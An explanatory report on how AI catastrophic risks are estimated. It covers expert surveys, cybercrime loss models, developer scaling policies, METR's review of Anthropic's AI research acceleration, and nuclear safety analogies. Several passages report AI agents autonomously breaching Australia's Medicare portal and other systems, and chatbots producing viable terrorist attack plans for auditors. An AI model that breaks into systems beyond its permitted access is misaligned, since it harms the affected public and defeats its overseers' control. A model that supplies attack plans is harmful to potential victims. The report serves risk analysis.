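This error about timing didn't make the whole study useless, because the institute had asked a conditional question. If the experts had only given an overall risk, they would have given the scenario little weight because they thought it unlikely. Instead, readers had an estimate for the scenario that actually occurred. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, while 1.5% adds up to about 14%. The median expert also thought that a combination of safeguards, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4%.

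The 1.5% is still a guess about an event with hardly any precedents. Doing well on a written test is also different from helping someone grow a virus. Experts who expected the test result in the 2030s may have assumed that AI would be much more capable overall by then, and they might have given a lower figure for a model that could pass the test but do little else.

### Why do 272 experts see so much catastrophe?

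The highest recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts that ran for three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. Under business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. Researchers have also used the Delphi format for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

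The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-copying, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, both averages fell to 12%, and only three other risks stayed above 10%. All 24 risks were still at 5% or more.

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap comes from how catastrophe was defined. The tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people or more. Saeri and colleagues counted events that caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. Hurricane Katrina passed it in 2005 without threatening civilisation.

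The definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two estimates. The biological study's yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years. That is a third of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the biological study's death threshold is one-tenth of the Delphi's. However, the Delphi category covers many more kinds of attack and also counts financial losses.

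The answer format may also have raised the figures. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea would put 20% on each level, which is close to what the panel gave its two highest risks. The experts' average severity for those risks was 3.49 out of 5, while an even spread would give 3, so they weren't answering at random. But people tend to give much larger probabilities when dividing them among five levels than when answering a "1 in X" question. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, and people who choose to study a danger probably take it more seriously than others do.

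Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing. Such agreement would be enough to show that these risks deserve attention, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

Readers also can't combine the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. A single AI-assisted attack, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If every catastrophe on the list fell within the most likely category, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, so the experts' answers are compatible with anything from about one in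 five to near certainty.

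## How are AI misuse scenarios selected, and which are left out?

A model of AI misuse adds up only the attacks its builders choose to include, and there are too many combinations of attacker, target and method to study them all. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a set of models of AI-assisted cybercrime in December 2025 and explained its choices in enough detail for readers to see what the models leave out.

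### From 560 combinations to nine

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes each attack by its actor, target and type. The five levels of actor come from RAND and range from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are sectors from official lists of critical infrastructure, and the attack types come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cybercrime. Five levels, 16 sectors and seven types make 560 combinations.

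With advice from cybersecurity experts, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed these down to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks that are common in historical data and removed pairings they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference. The last column shows how the AI of October 2025 changed the expected yearly loss in each model.

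| Actor level | Target | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hobbyists) | Organisations with money or valuable data | Fraudulent messages | Higher (the largest rise) |
| 2 | The same | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | The same | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| 3 | The same | Overloading online services | Higher |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
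| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 (leading states) | Government and defence | Espionage | Lower |

Murray and colleagues sorted the sectors into four groups: organisations with money or data, targets for spies, critical infrastructure, and transport with emergency services. With five levels of actor, that makes 20 possible pairings, but the nine scenarios cover only five. Each level of actor attacks just one group, and none attacks transport or emergency services.

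Some of the missing pairings aren't rare. For example, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, but none of the nine scenarios involves a state stealing money.

### From a scenario to an expected loss

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

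Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120, the attempts per gang to 30, the success rate to 3% and the cost per success to $600,000, the expected loss more than triples to about $65 million a year, although no single factor rises by more than half.

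The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If AI raises the chance for each step to 60%, the whole attack has about an 8% chance.

Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor without AI, mostly from records of the previous two or three years. They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a given task on a cybersecurity test but nothing harder. For each factor, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the extremes. An expert might say that between 80 and 400 gangs would attack, most likely 120, with 80% confidence. The experts then discussed one another's reasons in a workshop and estimated everything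 again.

Each scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

A simulation then combines the answers. It fits a probability distribution to each estimate, picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating the draw thousands of times, with an expert picked at random each time, would produce a distribution of expected losses. Drawing from one expert at a time avoids mixing one expert's high estimate of the damage with another's low estimate of the number of attackers.

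The resulting range shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how large the loss could be in a bad year. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably underestimates the risk where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately.

### Seven rises and two falls

AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The selection rules had already removed scenarios in which Murray and colleagues expected AI to help very little, so this proportion may not apply to cybercrime as a whole.

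The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The upper end of a misuse forecast therefore depends heavily on the factors that experts find hardest to bound.

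The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies the factors, the gap widened in the total, and the human experts sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed more with one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that totals based on simulated experts may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine scenarios.

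Narrow ranges also help explain why the expected loss fell in two scenarios. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose an attack without AI would cause between $1 million and $40 million in damage, and most likely $2 million, which gives a mean of about $8.2 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $3 million, but gives a range of only $2 million to $5 million, the mean falls by about 60%, to about $3.2 million, even though the expert thought AI would make a typical attack worse.

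Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### When history is a poor guide

Hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded targets, mostly because they lack the skill. If AI provides that skill, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A rule that removes historically rare pairings of attacker and target could therefore remove the ones that AI will change most. *Dark Speculation* calls inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

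These pairings are hard to add back because the equation multiplies the number of attackers without AI. If no hobbyist attacked a nuclear plant last year, that number is zero, and multiplying it by any amount still gives zero. Someone has to estimate the number of future attackers from scratch, which Murray and colleagues describe as a different challenge from estimating a relative change.

As a safeguard, the methodology paper has the modeller ask, after pruning by history and plausibility, which previously impossible attacks AI might enable, and add some novel elements. But the companion paper's four rules for choosing its nine scenarios don't include this novelty criterion. Two pairs of scenarios compare small and large targets to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger ones. The number of attackers using ransomware against large companies hardly rose, while more attackers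 turned to large infrastructure sites. Neither comparison shows what happens when much less skilled people attack those sites.

Some evidence also supports relying on history. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that AI has so far amplified existing patterns of terrorism rather than enabling catastrophic new ones. It cites Europol figures showing that attacks in 2024 were still conventional, most often arson. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

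But AI increasingly fits that description. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said in interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that they had started using AI years earlier. Past attacks may therefore be a better guide to the kinds of attack terrorists choose than to how many they attempt or how often they succeed.

### An attacker that isn't a person

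Murray and colleagues admit in the methodology paper that their selection favours historically common scenarios. Experts told them that AI might bring entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. They justify leaving these out by saying that they model only the next 12 months, when novel scenarios would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk.

An AI agent did carry out an attack within those 12 months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, with no human attacker behind it. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports hundreds of such breaches at companies and government bodies in Australia and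 the United States that year, by agents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

RAND's five levels could still describe how skilled such an agent is, but they are little help with the first two factors in the equation. The number of rogue agents depends on how many agents companies run, how often they misbehave and how well their developers contain them, whereas the number of criminal gangs depends on things like money and the risk of arrest. There is also no pre-AI record of rogue agents to use as a baseline.

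Investigators face a similar problem. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that they usually trace hackers through their contacts and infer their intentions from ideology or motive. An AI agent has no human associates, and its aims come from training that outsiders may not be able to inspect.

Strictly speaking, the Medicare breach wasn't misuse, since nobody deliberately used AI to cause harm. A misuse model can reasonably leave such cases to a separate model of loss of control. But either kind of incident can breach the same portal, so estimating a health system's total risk requires both models.

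The breach is consistent with Murray and colleagues' argument about size. Australia's prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, while ordinary cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year worldwide. Novel attackers may well have caused only a small share of the losses in 2026. That is a reason to give them a small number in a one-year model rather than leave them out, and the argument is much weaker for a five-year model.

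### Why a partial total can't show that AI is safe

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that many current methods may work as lower-bound estimates because they count only some of the ways harm can occur. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so this is partly self-criticism. According to the paper, such estimates are useful for finding the main routes to harm or comparing safeguards, but less suitable for setting safety thresholds, which call for upper bounds or worst cases.

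Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI model that adds more than $1 billion a year to expected cybercrime losses. The nine scenarios give only a lower bound on those added losses, because the list is incomplete. If they add up to $1.5 billion, that is enough to show that the model is over the limit. But if they add up to $400 million, the regulator still doesn't know whether the true total is below the limit, since the missing scenarios could add more than $600 million.

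The methodology paper proposes multiplying the threshold by the share of total risk that the scenarios cover. If they cover 20%, a limit of $1 billion for all cybercrime becomes $200 million for the nine scenarios. But if they actually cover only 5%, $200 million for the nine scenarios corresponds to $4 billion overall. Nobody has measured the share, and Jackson and colleagues say there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

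Modellers also leave out attack routes within each scenario. When an attacker can succeed in several ways, they normally add a "leak", the probability of success by a route they haven't listed. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Adding a 5% leak raises that to about 23%.

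Other assumptions push the SaferAI estimates up. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't add new defences in response. If safeguards block many attackers, the figure for a scenario could be too high. Some of Murray and colleagues' simplifications raise the estimates and others lower them, so the total is a lower bound only if the nine estimates are sound.

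### What 50 quiet years rule out

Murray and colleagues suggest that the lack of biological attacks in recent years could provide an upper bound on how likely such attacks are. A standard way to calculate this bound is to assume that an attack has the same chance p of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of no attacks in n years is then (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

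As far as is publicly known, no biological attack has killed more than 1,000 people in the past 50 years. The upper bound on the yearly chance of such an attack is therefore about 3/50, or 6%. This is weak reassurance, because it would take about 300 years without one to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it to 0.1%.

A quiet record is also weak evidence for choosing between much smaller risks. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, as biosecurity experts estimated, there would be an 86% chance of 50 years without one. At 1.5%, their estimate for a world with more capable AI, the chance would still be 47%.

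The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and people disagree about whether they have. OpenAI's o3 matched a team of virologists on a written test in April 2025. Someone who thinks the risk changed then can count less than two years without an event. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so short a period, and the full formula rules out only probabilities above about 80% a year.

A laboratory trial suggests that the written test result made less difference than it might seem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This evidence is much more direct than a written test, and it supports treating the years up to mid-2025 as one continuous record, at least for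 novices.

But a trial can find no significant difference even when AI has an effect. If 10% of novices would complete the tasks without AI and 20% with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss that doubling more than half the time.

The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who need less help with basic techniques. The models it tested are well over a year old, and Murray and colleagues note that evidence from such studies quickly becomes obsolete. Anyone who uses the 50-year record to bound the risk in 2027 has to assume that later models haven't changed the risk either.

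### Listing every hazard

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) try to avoid choosing scenarios at the start. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using this method work through a list of an AI system's features under four headings: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (the tools and access it has), and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm could follow if the system were good at something and what harm could follow if it were bad at it. They trace the paths between the system and the harm in both directions.

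This method is more likely to find unprecedented combinations. An assessor who reaches "can use the internet without supervision" on the list has to consider what the system might do with that access, even if no criminal has used it that way. The Medicare breach would therefore have been easier to anticipate with this method than with one that starts from known types of attacker.

This method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, according to Murray and colleagues. Nobody could collect 50 sets of estimates from each expert for every scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues instead use broad bands for likelihood and severity, and estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. If assessors know each probability only to within a factor of ten, the result can vary by a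 factor of 1,000, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand.

A range that wide is usually too imprecise for setting a budget, but it keeps the scenario on the list. Assessors could then use the SaferAI method on the few scenarios that look most important and leave the others in their broad bands. The list would still cover only the features somebody thought to include, so assessors would also need to allow for scenarios it misses.

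### Predicting the first disaster

Another approach is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

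In his interview with Pazzanese, Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. He expected such an event to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed model, which stays on its developer's servers.

Writing predictions down before the event is useful because it stops people from claiming afterwards that they saw it coming. But Casper's expectation about the model would be hard to disprove. Only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after such an attack many people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. The prediction needs a test for whether safeguards are good, agreed on in advance.

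Predictions about how the first attack will happen also leave out how likely it is, and nobody can check them until it happens. The SaferAI models are easier to test, because if one predicts ten times as much damage from some type of attack and losses stay flat, its builders know they need to revise it.

The pre-mortem covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, which Casper says concern AI companies and government institutes most. It leaves out attacks with conventional weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give these about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, reports that American government auditors got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings, in tests published in November 2026. A bombing planned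 with AI that killed 60 people would pass Casper's threshold for a major event but fall outside all nine predictions.

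## How large a jump in capability do AI developers allow for between tests?

A safety test covers one model and a limited set of questions, so the developer has to make assumptions about how far the next model will exceed the result and what the tested model will do once millions of people use it. If capability jumps further than the developer allowed for, staff or customers may be using the new capability before anyone has tested for it.

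### Buffers measured in computing power

The first safety frameworks expressed this margin as a multiple of effective computing power. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a passing model would stay below the danger threshold even with six times the effective computing power. The next test, at a fourfold increase, would then come before the buffer was used up.

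OpenAI's draft *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 planned tests at every doubling of effective compute, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. The threefold difference between companies training similar models suggests they chose these numbers largely by judgment.

A sixfold buffer works only if someone can predict how much six times the computing power would improve a model. In October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had used rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, although a developer needs a buffer least when improvement is smooth.

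The margin also has to allow for errors in the tests. Some of Anthropic's tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. The company also finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may have improved the tests, but it doubled the time in which untested improvements could accumulate.

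Google DeepMind also builds a buffer into the test scores. Its February 2025 framework sets an alert threshold low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. That spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level. The company can test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up, which is an advantage over a fixed multiple. But someone still has to forecast how much capability a model can gain in a few months.

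OpenAI has acted on forecasts of its next models. In June 2025 it said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level for biology. A month later it applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached it.

### From multiples to months

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used a fourfold increase as the trigger for new tests. It allowed the company to release a model under ordinary safeguards if staff judged the model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

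Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, replacing the multiple with regular reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish that analysis within 30 days.

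How much a model can improve between reports depends on the pace of progress. The policy's example baseline is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods, which together increase effective computing power ninefold. If that takes a year, twice that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

| Pace of progress | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
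| Baseline | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.3 times the baseline | 2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Twice the baseline | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Three times the baseline | 5.2-fold | 27-fold |

Six months of growth is less than the old fourfold trigger at the baseline pace but exceeds the sixfold buffer at twice that pace.

The separate analyses reduce this problem for public models, because a large enough improvement triggers an analysis regardless of the date. They help less with internal models, because the 30 days begin only when the company concludes that the risk has grown. Its staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

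### Which risks the law requires developers to consider

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin. The margin must account for possible capability gains after the assessment, tests that understate a model's abilities, and people getting around safeguards. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk level, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

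Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and write scenarios for every risk they identify. Under the Code, the number of scenarios, their level of detail and the size of the margin need only be "appropriate". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the "state of the art" risk modelling it calls for, and that experts have no consensus on what the term means.

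California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
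- a cyberattack or serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight
- an AI that evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a lot of costly crime. If a criminal gang directs an AI-assisted ransomware attack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack passes the financial threshold but fits none of the three descriptions. A hundred frauds that cost $50 million each add up to $5 billion, but no single incident is large enough. The attackers are people in all nine of Murray and colleagues' cybercrime scenarios, so a developer that assessed only what SB 53 covers could leave out all nine scenarios.

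Neither law sets a minimum probability. The AI Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects. In law, a harm is ordinarily foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if it was unlikely. Published research and past incidents therefore widen the range of foreseeable harms. After the Medicare breach, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into a government system.

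Companies more often write "plausible". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or irreversible. "Plausible" meant that somebody could identify a causal path to severe harm, a fairly generous test. The requirement that a danger be measurable is much stricter, and doesn't depend on how likely or harmful the danger is.

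Anthropic's current policy uses the word "plausible" both to widen the range of scenarios and to narrow it. Its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, so a risk counts until somebody can rule it out. But the policy also recommends that developers of the most advanced AI secure it against "the strongest plausible threat actors", which lets them ignore any attacker they consider implausible.

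### The acceleration missing from a risk report

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its size and framing. METR also objected that the overall argument "misses the possibility of substantial AI R&D acceleration".

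By August, Anthropic was reporting an acceleration, but the public and private versions of its next report gave different impressions of its size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic described the effect of AI as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

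The company's danger threshold was two, so the public wording left out the most important part of its range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR published this review in November, together with its own assessment of the acceleration. Over 11 weeks, its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

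Both Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how far that figure depends on METR's choices:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| With other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

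METR said that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well. It therefore also relied on other evidence when it judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and it says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

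The right margin depends on whether the gain was a single jump or a lasting change of pace. The old interval between tests is adequate again after a single jump, but every later interval is too long if the pace has doubled. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, followed by the old pace. The internal models make a lasting change more likely, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who rely on public releases would recognise such a change later than the company does.

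### A threshold met by expectation

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. One is AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three generations of models.

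Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that this meant doubling the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a calculation showing that doubling productivity would have been a much easier standard to meet. In the policy's example, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold progress a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to contribute the other 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast as before.

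Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling the rate without more computing power takes nine times as much research work. Cotra allows for a range of inputs and for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff guessed 12-fold in informal polls, which is weak support for that estimate at best.

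Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that it might cross it imminently. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

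The word "expect" gives the threshold a margin, because the company doesn't have to observe a doubling first. If it did, it could have argued for months about whether 1.9 was close enough to 2 while the models kept improving. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic could have announced this one earlier, since it already considered a factor above two plausible in its private August report.

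Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must send any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it to an outside reviewer. The policy also sets out stronger security and monitoring for this stage, but it doesn't require the company to stop development. Anthropic says it can't commit to the policy's strictest recommendations unless other developers follow them too.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has no equivalent wording about expected progress. It applies to AI that can replace the rare specialists such weapons require, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic needs to do a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so it should notice a step change by then. But it would have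 little time left to build new safeguards, and would have had no warning before its own staff started using the model.

### Predicting rare outputs of the same model

Developers have a better method for the other gap, between a small test and wide use of the same model. A model may answer a dangerous request only once in 10,000 tries, which a test with 1,000 requests will probably miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives a method for predicting such failures without having to observe one.

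They measure the probability, however small, that each test query produces the harmful output, and track how the highest probability grows as they add queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance.

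Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

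The method assumes that the tail has a particular shape, called a Gumbel tail, and estimates it from only the ten highest-scoring queries, so an unlucky sample can distort the forecast. But assuming a different shape can produce much larger errors. Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, so that typical cases determine the tail. When they forecast how often a query would pass a given danger level, their own method was off by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and the log-normal method by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

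The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to refusals would break that assumption, as would customers who find new uses for the model. The largest deployments in the experiments had only about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day.

The method does not cover new models. Each probability applies to only one model, and further training can change all of them at once, including the slope that the forecast extends. A developer can repeat the measurements once the new model exists, but the old measurements give no information about instructions that only the new model knows.

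## What happened when nuclear and climate assessments left events out?

Most exclusions in AI forecasts are too recent for anyone to know their consequences. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists have been setting ranges for decades, long enough for some of their exclusions to prove mistaken. They left out some events because they judged them too unlikely to matter. They left out others without judging them, because they couldn't calculate the likelihood or size of those events, which are not necessarily rare.

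### The worst event a plant must withstand

Engineers design a nuclear plant around design-basis events, which are the worst floods, earthquakes and equipment failures that it must withstand without a dangerous release of radiation. If the design-basis flood is 5 metres, the owner has to show that the plant would survive it, but doesn't have to show that the plant would survive a 6-metre flood. The design basis is therefore an upper bound on the scenarios that the safety systems have to handle.

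Risk studies also look beyond that bound. Most follow the model of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led for the American nuclear regulator. His team started from initiating events, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They multiplied the probabilities along each path, added up the paths that ended in a melted core, and got a chance of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team left out sabotage because it had no way to estimate how often people would attempt it. In 1978, a review group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and the regulator soon withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

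Later studies start with a long list of initiating events and shorten it. Analysts usually drop an event if it can't happen at the site, if another event on the list would do at least as much damage in the same way and at least as often, or if it is too rare. For hazards near a plant, such as an explosion on a passing train, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan sets the cut-off at about a one in 10 million chance per year of an accident that exposes people to more radiation than the rules allow. A one in a million chance is acceptable if the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also lets analysts drop a type of hazard that they can show occurs less than once in 10 million years. For natural hazards, it sets the design basis at a severity with a one in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year.

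The one-in-10,000 annual chance applies to each site and each hazard separately. If 100 independent sites each run for 40 years, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of them gets a flood worse than its design basis. Such a flood wouldn't necessarily cause an accident, because plants have safety margins.

It is also very hard to show that a hazard is that rare. Under the 3/n rule for records with no events, the upper bound on the yearly chance of a large flood falls to one in 10,000 only after 30,000 years without one. Analysts therefore have to rely on geology and models, and the cut-off is only as reliable as those are.

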